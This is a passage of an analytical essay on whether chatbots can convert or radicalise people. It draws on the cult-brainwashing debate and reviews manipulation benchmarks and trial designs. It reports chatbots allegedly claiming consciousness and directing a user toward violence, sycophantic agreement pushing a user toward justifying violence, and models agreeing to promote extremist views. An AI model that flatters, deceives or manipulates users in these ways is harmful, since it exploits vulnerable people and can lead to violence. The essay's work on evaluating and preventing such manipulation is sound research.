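The psychiatrists disagreed about how ill Chail was. The BBC (2023) reported that Nigel Blackwood, who gave evidence for the prosecution, saw no fundamental break with reality at the time. The BBC also reported that the judge found Chail had acted on homicidal thoughts that came before his psychosis. According to the legal blog obiterj (2023), the judge sentenced him to nine years in custody under an order that began with hospital treatment.

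Chail's relationship with Sarai lasted just over three weeks, and he had already chosen his cause and his weapon when it began. These dates do not support the account by Dukić and colleagues, who treat the case as a model example of chatbot radicalisation and describe a prolonged relationship in which his fantasy developed into a belief that the killing would be moral. Sarai more likely strengthened his resolve and made death more attractive to him. Nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

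### Other cases linked to violence

By December 2025, Allen knew of only one other case in which a chatbot might have politically radicalised someone. A 17-year-old in France, accused of using ChatGPT to prepare a foiled jihadist attack, claimed that the model had partly radicalised him, though a suspect has an obvious reason to share the blame. Allen also describes Stein-Erik Soelberg, an American who killed his mother in 2025 because he believed she was spying on him and had tried to poison him. A chatbot allegedly reinforced these paranoid beliefs, but he was not acting for a cause.

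Allen compares such cases with John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981 to impress an actress from the film *Taxi Driver*. A huge number of people had seen the film, but only one reacted this way. Allen expects chatbot radicalisation to be very rare too, but less rare than that, because a chatbot, unlike a film, adapts to the person using it.

Some attackers have used chatbots without any sign that a chatbot changed their beliefs. Dukić and colleagues cite a school stabbing in Finland and the bombing of a fertility clinic in California as cases where people used AI while exploring plans or targets. They also discuss the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account for violent activity months earlier, but the ban does not show where the attacker's ideas came from.

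If his family's allegations are true, the chatbot set the direction in Jonathan Gavalas's case. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes their lawsuit against Google. Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Gemini in August 2025 for travel plans and help with writing. According to the lawsuit, after he switched to its voice mode, the chatbot told him it was conscious and in love with him, and convinced him that federal agents were watching him to suppress evidence of AI consciousness. In late September it allegedly sent him to Miami International Airport to destroy a truck carrying a humanoid robot, along with any witnesses. No truck appeared, and he later died by suicide.

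In this account, Gavalas, unlike Chail, had no known grievance or plan beforehand. Google has said the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. If so, he may have supplied some of the story himself, though a role-play can also lead a person to believe the story. The full transcript could help settle who supplied it by showing whether he or the chatbot first mentioned the agents, the robot and the truck.

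## When changing someone's worldview is manipulation

A good teacher may deliberately change a student's outlook without wronging the student, so whether an influence was wrong depends on more than who set the direction of the change. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. People who evaluate chatbots have to distinguish it from honest persuasion, and so do courts, because the European Union bans some manipulative AI. Psychologists and sociologists tried to make the same distinction during a long dispute over whether new religious movements brainwashed their members.

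### Singer's account of thought reform

The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" to Western readers in 1951. The word translates a Chinese phrase for the way the Communist government rid people of their old beliefs. Margaret Singer, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that some religious and self-improvement groups had developed similar programmes that worked without imprisoning people. She called the process thought reform.

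In Singer's account, the process works because the person does not notice it. A newcomer takes a series of small steps without knowing where they lead. The group makes the newcomer dependent on it by filling their time and reducing their contact with friends and family. It punishes old habits and opinions and rewards new ones. It also answers every objection, usually by blaming the person who raised it. When one woman asked to visit her dying grandmother, her group told her the request was selfish. Singer did not claim that these methods worked on everyone or that their effects were permanent.

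The American Psychological Association (APA) appointed Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion. *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, which Singer, Goldstein and colleagues submitted as a draft in 1986, lists techniques they considered unethical, including isolating people from friends and family, exhausting them, controlling their information and making them afraid to leave. It also proposes a scale of influence. At one end, a therapist helps clients clarify their own thoughts, and at the other, a group uses physical restraint and forced confession. The scale mainly separates influence that respects a person's choice from influence that aims only at compliance.

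Singer and colleagues conceded that no reliable data compared harm in cults with harm in the rest of society, and that many members seemed unharmed or even better off.

### What the APA's review board decided

Two outside experts and two members of the American Psychological Association's board for social and ethical responsibility reviewed the task force's draft report. The board rejected it on 11 May 1987. In the association's *Memorandum* (1987), the board told the task force that the report lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. It added that it did not have enough information "to guide us in taking a position on this issue".

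People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Introvigne, in *Liar, Liar*, argues that the report faithfully stated the theory of brainwashing in religious movements, so in rejecting the report the board also rejected the theory. He directs CESNUR, a research centre that opposes brainwashing theories of religion. Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000), in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association*, reply that the board rejected one report and took no position on the theory.

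Amitrani and Di Marzio's reading fits the text better. Introvigne can explain the sentence about insufficient information only by supposing that "this issue" meant unethical persuasion in general. One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that brainwashing "is not a recognized theoretical concept", but the board enclosed his letter without adopting that statement.

Introvigne has better evidence in a court brief that the APA joined in February 1987. The brief stated that scientists did not accept the theory as applied to new religions. The APA withdrew within weeks, after critics complained that it was prejudging its own task force, but it said its reasons were procedural and it was not endorsing the opposite view. So the board's decision did not show that the theory was false, but it left Singer's side without the professional endorsement it had sought, and that side still had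 to gather most of its evidence.

Religion Watch's *Brainwashing's second act still targeting religion* (2026) reports a claim by Introvigne and Marco Respinti that brainwashing rhetoric now influences how people interpret laws against human trafficking.

### Objections to the theory

The most common objection to claims of brainwashing is that such a powerful technique should have produced much larger movements. In *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, Richardson (1993) notes that most people ignored or rebuffed recruiters and that many who joined soon left, as Barker also found in London. The Unification Church probably never had more than 10,000 American members.

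Richardson also objects that the theory came from a very different setting. It drew on studies by the psychiatrist Robert Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein of people who had been through Communist indoctrination, often as prisoners. Lifton studied 40 people and described 11 in detail, and Schein's original sample was 15 American civilians. Both found that the methods mostly produced short-term compliance. If captivity and threats seldom changed what prisoners believed, lectures and friendly attention seem unlikely to work better on people who could walk out.

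Critics also argued that people often used the word "brainwashing" to express dislike of a group. The sociologist Thomas Robbins observed that people called a church's warmth towards newcomers "love bombing", but praised the same warmth at centres that helped former members readjust. Catherine Grady, who reviewed the task force's report for the APA, wrote that the techniques it described were indistinguishable from those of advertising, elementary schools, mainstream churches and Weight Watchers. The label was still popular, and Richardson cites a survey of 383 people in a Nevada county in which 30 per cent agreed that it takes brainwashing to make someone join a cult.

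### Replies and the cost of leaving

Low joining rates do not show that the people who joined chose freely. If a fraudulent email fools only one reader in 10,000, that reader has still been defrauded. Robbins conceded that neither failed recruitment nor frequent departures could settle the dispute, because Singer's side could always answer that the people who refused or left had not been vulnerable.

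"Brainwashing" can mean either a programme or its result. Kent and Lindquist point out in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (2020) that a group may run such a programme and fail to change anyone. High failure rates are therefore evidence against the power of the methods, but not against the claim that using them is wrong.

Kent and Lindquist also report that Barker, whose figures had done much to discredit the theory, later interviewed a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed as a suicide bomber. Barker concluded that social pressures had controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible" degree.

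The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki moved the argument from how people enter a group to how hard they find it to leave. Zablocki (2005) assumes that charismatic groups attract members by ordinary means, so he can accept all of Barker's findings on recruitment. He uses "brainwashing" only for what some groups then do to a few of their members. The group breaks down the member's old identity through repeated confession, while alternating between approval and rejection. The member comes to accept whatever the leader currently teaches and depend on the group for self-esteem. Eventually, the thought of separation causes panic, and obeying seems easier than leaving.

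Zablocki uses "exit cost" to mean what a person feels they would lose by leaving a group. In principle, it equals the smallest bribe that would persuade them to leave. Zablocki claims only that members' exit costs have become very high, not that they have lost their free will.

He also predicts that a group will use the process only when running it costs less than the group saves by no longer having to watch its members. A chatbot would lower both the cost and the savings, since it can talk to people and keep track of them for very little money, so we can't tell from this comparison whether AI makes such programmes more likely.

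The difficulty of leaving a group is not enough to show that anyone did wrong. A happily married person would also demand an enormous bribe to leave their spouse, and Robbins asked whether that made them a prisoner. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* describes interviews with people born into new religious movements. Many put off leaving because it would mean breaking with their parents, although nobody had recruited them. It matters whether people who leave would lose something they value for its own sake, such as a marriage, or face a penalty that someone has added to keep them in, such as an order to their family to shun them.

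### Criteria that look at the method

The brainwashing dispute suggests a way to avoid condemning a group merely for its beliefs. An evaluator can examine how someone changed another person's worldview, then imagine the same methods used to promote a doctrine the evaluator likes. If the verdict changes, it was based on the doctrine rather than the methods. The same standard applies to a chatbot that leads people out of an extremist movement.

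Five features of the method matter most, and each interferes with a person's ability to judge the new view:

- **Deception about aims or identity.** People cannot allow for a persuader's interests if they do not know who the persuader is. The legal scholar Richard Delgado argued that cults told recruits the truth only once they were too tired and dependent to use it. Robbins doubted that such deception was common or lasted more than about three weeks, but he agreed that it was wrong.
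- **Exploitation of distress.** Religions have always offered comfort to unhappy people, and there is nothing wrong with that. The wrong lies in using fear or grief to stop someone from examining a claim, or in making the distress worse so that they stay.
- **Discouragement of outside ties.** Friends and relatives can notice mistakes that the person has missed. A persuader who tells someone not to listen to them is removing a check on the persuader's own claims.
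- **Pressure to commit before reflection.** A deadline may be real, as with an election. An invented one serves mainly to prevent second thoughts.
- **Obstacles to leaving.** These are penalties that someone has added, as opposed to the ordinary loss of something good.

All five are matters of degree, so they do not set a sharp boundary. Grady's comparison with advertising is therefore a weaker objection than it looks. Some advertisements do exploit people's fears, and an evaluator can criticise them for that without calling them brainwashing.

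Three invented cases show how the criteria work. Ana asks a chatbot for the best case for veganism. It explains the arguments about animal suffering, gives the main counterarguments when she asks for them, and corrects a statistic she has misread. Within a year she is an activist and has mostly new friends.

Martin's wife has died, and at night he talks to a companion chatbot that a sect secretly runs. The chatbot tells him that his wife is trying to reach him, that his daughter is too worldly to understand, and that he must pledge himself to the sect by Sunday or lose contact with his wife for good.

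Joel is angry with his city's officials after losing his home. A general-purpose AI assistant agrees with each of his complaints, and with each slightly stronger conclusion he draws from them. After three months, he believes that violence against officials is justified, although nobody at the company that runs the assistant wanted him to believe this.

| Criterion | Ana | Martin | Joel |
|---|---|---|---|
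| Deception about aims or identity | No | Yes, the sect hides its role | Partly, since he mistakes automatic agreement for an informed opinion |
| Exploitation of distress | No | Yes | Partly, since it feeds his anger, though not by design |
| Discouragement of outside ties | No | Yes, it discredits his daughter | Only if it sides with him against friends who object |
| Pressure to commit | No | Yes, an invented deadline | No |
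| Obstacles to leaving | No | Yes, the threatened loss of his wife | No |

Ana has changed at least as much as the others, but the chatbot did not manipulate her. It would have done so if a company selling meat substitutes had secretly instructed it to win her over, even with the same arguments. Martin might not have been manipulated if a church had openly run a chatbot for the bereaved that taught him the same doctrine about the dead, suggested that he bring his daughter to a service, and left him to decide in his own time. An evaluator could reach that conclusion even while thinking the doctrine false.

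### Whether manipulation requires intent

Joel's case is harder because nobody was trying to change his mind. The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make them believe, want or feel something that the manipulator regards as a mistake. On this view, an adviser who sincerely gives bad advice is not a manipulator, and neither is a chatbot that has no goal for what Joel believes. A good reason to require intent is that people resent manipulation partly because someone has used them, and without intent it is hard to tell a manipulator from a misleading book.

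Other philosophers think people can manipulate without meaning to. In 2014 Kate Manne gave the example of a woman who showers neglectful relatives with expensive presents. She believes she is being generous, but the best explanation of why she gives the presents is that they make the relatives feel guilty. In 2022 Michael Klenk described manipulation as careless influence, in which someone seeks an effect without caring whether the method gives the other person good reasons.

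Singer and colleagues thought that intent mattered, but that good intentions did not excuse everything. They called pressure exploitative when it served the influencer and caretaking when it served the person under pressure. They considered caretaking acceptable towards a young child but not towards a capable adult. Jeffrey Fisher, one of the APA's outside reviewers, objected that influencers' motives are hard to classify. Motives are even harder to identify in a chatbot, because its behavior comes from training that nobody fully planned.

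The view that manipulation doesn't require intent is more useful for judging the influence itself. Joel took the chatbot's agreement as evidence that he was right. If it would have agreed just as readily with the opposite opinion, its agreement was not evidence at all, and he had no way of knowing that. His judgement went wrong in the same way as if someone had planned it. By contrast, every reader of a misleading book sees the same argument, so other people can check it and warn him.

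Intent matters more when we decide whom to blame. The philosopher Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that a manipulator may simply want a result and be reckless about how to get it. A company that wants Joel to keep returning, and knows that its model flatters people into extreme views, fits that description even if it has no interest in his politics. A company that had no reason to expect the problem is much less at fault.

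### Whether later approval justifies the change

Suppose Martin joins the sect and says two years later that it saved him. His approval doesn't show that the chatbot treated him fairly. A successful conversion changes the standards by which people judge their lives, so he would probably approve whether or not the method was fair. Kent and Lindquist quote Barker's observation that members of strict groups often insisted they felt freer than before they joined.

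In the 1970s and 1980s, some families hired deprogrammers to talk their relatives out of new religions, sometimes after kidnapping them. Richardson remarks that a deprogramming succeeds when the person comes to believe that the group had brainwashed them and that the deprogrammer is rescuing them. If later approval were enough to justify changing someone's worldview, it would justify the sect's deception of Martin, and it would equally justify his daughter having him kidnapped if he thanked her afterward.

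Regret is not reliable evidence of manipulation either. CREST's *twist how beliefs may come and go*, from a British centre for security research, notes that people who leave a group on bad terms tend to describe it more negatively, especially if those around them disapprove of the group. A former member's claim of manipulation may be true, but it needs the same checking as a current member's praise.

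Approval should still count for something. Everyone's values come partly from influences they did not choose, and the values Martin held before he joined do not automatically take priority over those he holds now. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences, such as having a child, change people's values so much that people cannot properly assess those experiences beforehand. Conversion may be one of them. If so, whether Martin would have agreed beforehand does not settle the matter either.

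His approval means more if he still gives it when he could realistically withdraw it. He would need to know that the sect ran the chatbot and invented the deadline, to have time away from both, and to be able to talk to his daughter and leave without a penalty. If he still wanted to stay, others would have good reason to respect his decision. The sect would nevertheless have wronged him, just as a surgeon who operates without consent wrongs a patient who is later grateful.

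## How to test models for conversion risk

A company has to test its chatbot to learn whether it converts people. Asking users whether they are happy with how they have changed is not enough, because converts judge the change by their new standards. Most current tests measure whether a model can shift an opinion or whether it goes along with a dangerous idea. Conversion is harder to test for because it is rare and slow, and because deliberately converting participants could seriously wrong them.

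### What companies and the EU track

In late 2023, OpenAI drafted a safety framework that graded risks from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only three areas and leaves out persuasion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

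These criteria fit the risks from weapons better than the risk of conversion, because conversion is hard to measure, seldom happens immediately, and can be reversed. Most of the people who joined the Unification Church in Barker's study left within two years. But people who leave cannot always recover the marriage or career they gave up in the meantime.

OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion from the framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models given extra training for a particular purpose. That omission matters for conversion too, because a movement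 that wanted to use a chatbot to win converts might well start by fine-tuning an existing model.

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its own framework as a critical capability level, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still includes this level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, objects that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

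The framework lists manipulation under misuse, next to weapons and cyberattacks. It therefore fits the case of Martin, whose invented sect secretly ran a companion chatbot, better than that of Joel. Nobody misused Joel's assistant, which agreed with him until he believed in violence.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models must assess. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all signed. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess a risk in Europe that its own framework does not track. The code focuses mainly on strategic influence over large populations or powerful decision-makers, which again fits Martin's case better than Joel's.

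Anthropic wants its model Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints when asked, but generally to avoid persuading people who have not asked. An evaluator can check this rule about conduct directly by reading conversations and noting who raised an idea first. A capability threshold needs a different kind of test, because a model can be very persuasive without ever trying to persuade anyone.

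Google DeepMind (2026) studied manipulation by measuring both whether a model changes people ("efficacy") and how readily it tries to ("propensity"). The researchers randomly assigned participants to a comparison condition without AI, a model with explicit steering, or one without. They measured attitudes before and after, then gave participants a task that tested their behaviour and debriefed them. Measuring behaviour as well as opinion is an improvement, because the two showed little relation in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments. However, the task came at the end of the session, so it shows only what someone will do that day.

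### Tests of what chatbots do

Other tests examine the chatbot's replies without using human participants. Elevate, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) from the Christchurch Call Foundation, is the most relevant to conversion. The foundation supports commitments that governments and technology companies made in 2019, after a terrorist livestreamed the murder of 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice, one of Elevate's developers, about testing 11 chatbots.

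Rice explained that earlier safety work on extremism had focused on practical help with tasks such as planning an attack or producing propaganda. Elevate covers an earlier stage, when a person's motivation is still forming. In its exploration scenarios, a simulated user looks for information, and a good chatbot recognises when it should decline to answer fully. In its expression scenarios, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot has to respond without pushing the user further towards an ideology.

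In the test that Windeler and Rice describe in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, the team based the simulated users' messages on published evidence about extremists. A panel that included people who help others leave violent movements checked that the messages were realistic. Each conversation has several turns because safeguards can break down as a conversation goes on. For example, *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests, the companion chatbot Nomi announced after ten exchanges that it would no longer defend feminism.

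Judges score each Elevate conversation on three criteria. The most basic is that a chatbot should avoid ideological escalation, whether by endorsing the user's views or introducing new ones. A chatbot fails a scenario if most judges fail it. Rice defends this rule by arguing that people disagree about where harm begins at such an early stage. The rule is sensible, but a pass can hide a lot of concern. If two of five judges saw escalation in every conversation, the chatbot would still get a perfect score. Publishing the judges' split for each conversation would solve this.

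*CoMPASS*, a benchmark from November 2026, tests how chatbots respond to parasocial behaviour, in which a person treats a one-sided relationship as if it were mutual. An AI plays a user who keeps pressing for more. If the chatbot expresses caution or suggests talking to real people, the simulated user may briefly acknowledge this but must then escalate again, perhaps from another angle. The conversation ends early only if the chatbot has clearly and repeatedly refused, or has given in so completely that the simulated user has nothing left to ask for. Friendliness alone does not count as giving in.

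This design measures how long a chatbot resists, which matters because real users can be persistent. But the simulated user never follows the chatbot's advice, such as phoning a friend, as a real user might. A chatbot that is good at persuading users to change course therefore scores no higher than one that just keeps refusing.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* examined whether evaluators are testing the product people use. Most automated tests send messages to a model through its API, a channel meant for software, whereas most people use an app or website. The researchers held 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some through the API and some through the chat interface, and had two research assistants and GPT-5 grade them. The results differed greatly between the two routes. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less.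 A good score through the API is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in the app or on the website.

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. Many leading models agreed to promote conspiracy theories or glorify terrorism when told to. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that the GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. Measuring attempts makes sense for conversion, because an attempt that fails with one person may succeed with another who is at a turning point. However, these tests cover models that are asked to persuade, and spiralism seems to have spread without anyone telling ChatGPT to promote it.

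### Whether simulated users predict people

Simulated users cost little and let researchers test what a chatbot will say to a given kind of user without putting real people at risk. FAR.AI's researchers think language models simulating users are too unrealistic to show what a person would come to believe in response, and there is now good evidence for this.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people message by message. They analysed 255 conversations in which GPT-5 argued with an American participant about a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid". In most of them, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 at the start, after each of GPT-5's messages, and at the end.

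Ratings from a subset of 84 people showed that 44 hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position. The other 40 moved sharply early on, then drifted part of the way back, and ended about 44 points closer. The split may be partly an artefact, because the researchers' method divides people into groups even when they vary smoothly. Even so, an average shift poorly describes the people who change most.

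The researchers then replaced the participants with three kinds of simulated user. The simplest was a language model told to play a person with a given opinion. The second was also told how the person's beliefs were connected. The third used a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities. In the social media example, one belief in the network might be that short videos reduce attention span. This third simulator splits each message into claims, and each claim raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs it relates to. A claim has more effect if it is relevant and uses a kind of appeal that the simulated person responds to. The network then updates the person's overall opinion, and a language model writes a reply to match.

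A language model rated how human each conversation looked, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, the Bayesian user 81 and the plain one about 65. A more revealing test had the persuader only repeat that the claim was true or false. The two simpler simulated users moved further in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. For example, the plain user's opinion on internet censorship shifted by 89 points after repetition and by less than one point after arguments. The Bayesian user moved less in response to repetition, as a sensible person would.

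The choice of simulated user affects which chatbots look dangerous. The researchers ranked six persuaders: five leading models and the program that only repeated the claim. The repeating program came second with the plain simulated user, first with the one given a description of its beliefs, and last with the Bayesian user. A company that relied on a plain simulated user could therefore spend its effort on the wrong model.

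The simpler users could also be easier to move in one direction than the other. One that began firmly opposed to letting felons vote moved 92 points towards support, while one that began firmly in favour did not move at all. In a test of conversion, a bias like this would make one ideology look far more persuasive than its rival.

The Bayesian user was much worse at predicting individuals. When Moore, Goodman and colleagues matched simulated users to participants with similar starting beliefs, all three kinds of simulated user were wrong by 14 or 15 points on average, about as far off as another participant with similar beliefs. They describe this comparison as a pilot. They also note that their model leaves out trust built up in a relationship and threats to a person's identity, and that it has not been tested over long periods. These are what matter most in Lofland and Stark's account of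 conversion, so even the best simulated user models only how someone responds to arguments.

### What the tests leave out

The next table pairs each condition for conversion with the study or benchmark that comes closest to testing it. It includes Kirk and colleagues' trial of relationship-seeking AI.

| Condition | Closest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Affective bond | Kirk and colleagues' trial; *CoMPASS* | Whether people who grow attached adopt the chatbot's outlook |
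| Weak outside ties | Kirk and colleagues' trial, which asked about contact with friends and family | Whether anyone else knows what the person discusses with the chatbot |
| Turning point | Elevate's grievance scenarios | Whether real people in a crisis respond differently from people whose lives are stable |
| Strong emotion | Moore, Goodman and colleagues' ratings of emotional appeals | The emotional state of the person reading them |
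| Public commitment | Google DeepMind's behavioural task | Whether people keep acting on the belief for months, in front of people they know |

The conditions also work together, as they did in the D.P., so a chatbot might pass a separate test for each one and still be a problem for a lonely, recently divorced user who talks to it every night.

### A better evaluation

A better evaluation would first use simulated users to examine the chatbot's conduct, and then follow real people who had agreed to take part.

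Suppose evaluators simulate a user, Nadia, who has just divorced and moved to a new city. She talks to the chatbot every evening for three simulated months, through the public app with memory switched on, and starts to wonder about a demanding new faith. When her sister raises doubts during a Sunday phone call, the evaluators record whether the chatbot suggests hearing her out or explains her doubts away. When Nadia thinks of announcing her new faith at work, they record whether it asks what she would lose or urges her on. They also note whether it invents a deadline, and whether the chatbot or Nadia first mentions each new belief.

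Unlike the simulated user in *CoMPASS*, Nadia should be able to change her mind, so that a chatbot gets credit for good advice. The faith should vary between runs and sometimes be one the evaluators like. In some runs, she should have thought carefully, heard the objections and decided to convert. A chatbot that obstructs her in those runs fails, just as it would if it pressed her to join.

Evaluators also need a second Nadia who is happily married and settled, since only a comparison can show whether the chatbot treats people in crisis differently. They can compare the two using a difference in differences, the calculation Seckin and colleagues used in their experiments on AI characters. In an invented example, the chatbot discourages the divorced Nadia from confiding in her sister in 15 per cent of conversations about faith and 6 per cent of conversations about cooking. For the settled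 Nadia, the figures are 6 and 5 per cent. The subject of faith adds 9 percentage points for the divorced Nadia and 1 point for the settled one, so the crisis accounts for an extra 8 points. A real result like this would be a clear warning.

The second stage needs people because the first would not show that anyone had converted. Researchers would recruit volunteers and record their outlook before they used the chatbot, then question them again after six months and a year. This would avoid the main weakness of the older studies, which relied on converts' memories of their earlier lives.

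Researchers should base their questions on the definition of conversion. To detect a new worldview, they could ask participants to explain an ordinary setback, such as a missed promotion, and see whether their explanations have changed. To detect a new identity, they could ask participants to describe themselves. They should also ask participants whom they confide in and, with permission, ask those people what they have noticed. Finally, they should check behavior, such as hours volunteered and money given, because people can sincerely profess a new worldview without acting on it.

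Companies could also check the two stages against each other. If versions of a chatbot that do badly with Nadia also change more people's lives, companies could use the cheaper Nadia test with some confidence; if not, it is measuring the wrong behavior.

None of this shows which changes are bad. *DeliberationBench* tries to separate beneficial from harmful influence by comparing it with the effects of public deliberation. That standard is reasonable for tax policy but poor for faith, because someone who converts after long, careful thought may end up far from what most people would conclude. Signs of manipulation, such as deception and obstacles to leaving, are a better guide here.

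### How many people a trial needs

If researchers follow 2,000 chatbot users for a year and nobody converts, they can rule out only conversion rates above about 0.15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no conversions would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent. Among a billion similar users, that rate would produce 1.5 million converts.

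Such a trial could still easily detect a high conversion rate. If a chatbot were as effective as the workshops Barker studied, where 4 per cent of guests were full-time members two years later, about 80 of the 2,000 participants would convert. To lower the upper limit on the conversion rate to one in 100,000, researchers would need to find no conversions among 300,000 people.

In practice there would be some conversions, because people also convert without any help from AI. Researchers would therefore need a comparison group and would have to detect a difference between two small rates. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number of people in each is:

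*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two conversion rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If a chatbot doubled the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the bracket would be 0.002995 and the denominator 0.000001. The trial would need about 23,500 people in each group and would produce roughly 24 conversions in one group and 47 in the other.

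People also drop out. The Talk2AI study kept about 29 per cent of the people who registered. At that rate, a year-long trial would have to recruit about 161,000 people to finish with 47,000.

Measurement errors are an even bigger problem. Suppose a questionnaire identifies every convert but also wrongly counts one in 200 non-converts as a convert. Each group would then contain about 117 false converts, who would far outnumber the real ones.

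| What the trial tries to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Conversions rising from 0.1% to 0.2%, with perfect measurement | 23,500 |
| The same rise, with one false positive per 200 non-converts | 102,000 |
| Conversions rising from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| A warning sign rising from 10% to 13% | 1,800 |

The second row is the best reason to interview everyone a questionnaire identifies as a convert, and to talk to their friends. The third row would be a reason to recruit people at a turning point, if their rate of conversion really is ten times higher. Nobody knows whether it is, and the results of such a study would apply only to people like them.

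A trial could measure a warning sign that is more common than conversion, such as a new belief about how to live that the person has discussed only with a chatbot (fourth row). This would make the trial affordable, but it is only useful if the warning sign predicts conversion, and finding that out would also take a large study. Only AI companies already have enough users. They often release an update to some people before others, and with consent they could compare the two groups a year later for little more than the cost of the interviews.

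Tests with simulated users also need large samples to catch rare behaviour, but large samples are much easier to get because software can produce the conversations without evaluators having to recruit anyone. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of something that a chatbot does once in 1,000 conversations, evaluators need about 3,000 conversations.

### What researchers may do to people

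Participants in experiments know someone is watching them, and most take part for the money. Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided both problems by not telling people they were in an experiment.

*Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract, reports an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts. For some posts, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

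| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, using guesses about the person | 18% |
| AI, using only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Human members | 3% |

The AI clearly did well with people who had come to argue about things they cared about. The exact rates are less certain, because the researchers excluded every post that was later deleted, leaving 478. If people were more likely to delete a post when the discussion annoyed them, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. A delta is also a small concession, and one example in the abstract is about whether physics teachers should earn more than English teachers.

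The university's ethics committee approved the study. A researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted, and the team promised in the abstract to tell the community once the experiment was over. But nobody on the forum had agreed to argue with a machine or to have their politics inferred from their posting history, and they could not withdraw from a study they did not know about. The researchers report in the abstract that users never raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. They treat this as a sign of how well AI accounts could blend into online communities, but it also means that users had no chance to protect themselves.

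Researchers who deceive participants usually try to remedy it by explaining everything afterwards. Moore, Goodman and colleagues obtained consent, warned participants that some topics might be contentious, and explained the deception at the end. That is probably enough for a study that changes an opinion about social media, but it would not be enough for one that converts someone. A person who had left a spouse for a new faith would not get the marriage back by learning that the chatbot was part of a study, and might no longer want it back. That person's approval would not justify what the researchers had done, for the same reasons that Martin's gratitude would not justify the sect's deception.

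Full disclosure also has a drawback, because people who know that a chatbot may try to change their worldview will be on their guard, and the trial would underestimate its effect on people who are not. A fair compromise is to tell volunteers that the study is about how chatbots affect beliefs and relationships, that they may get one of several versions, and that they will learn the details at the end. Each volunteer could also name a friend the researchers may contact, and an independent panel could stop the trial if it began to harm people.

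Researchers should not assign anyone to a chatbot that is trying to convert them, least of all during a crisis. They can instead give half the participants an ordinary assistant and the other half a version its makers believe is safer. If fewer people using the safer version lose touch with their friends or adopt a belief they have discussed only with the assistant, the difference shows how much the ordinary version contributed. No participant uses a worse chatbot than one they could have downloaded anyway. This design cannot show what a determined sect could achieve with a chatbot built to convert people. To study that, evaluators can only use simulated users and learn from people who have already been through such a conversion.

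## Safeguards matched to each mechanism

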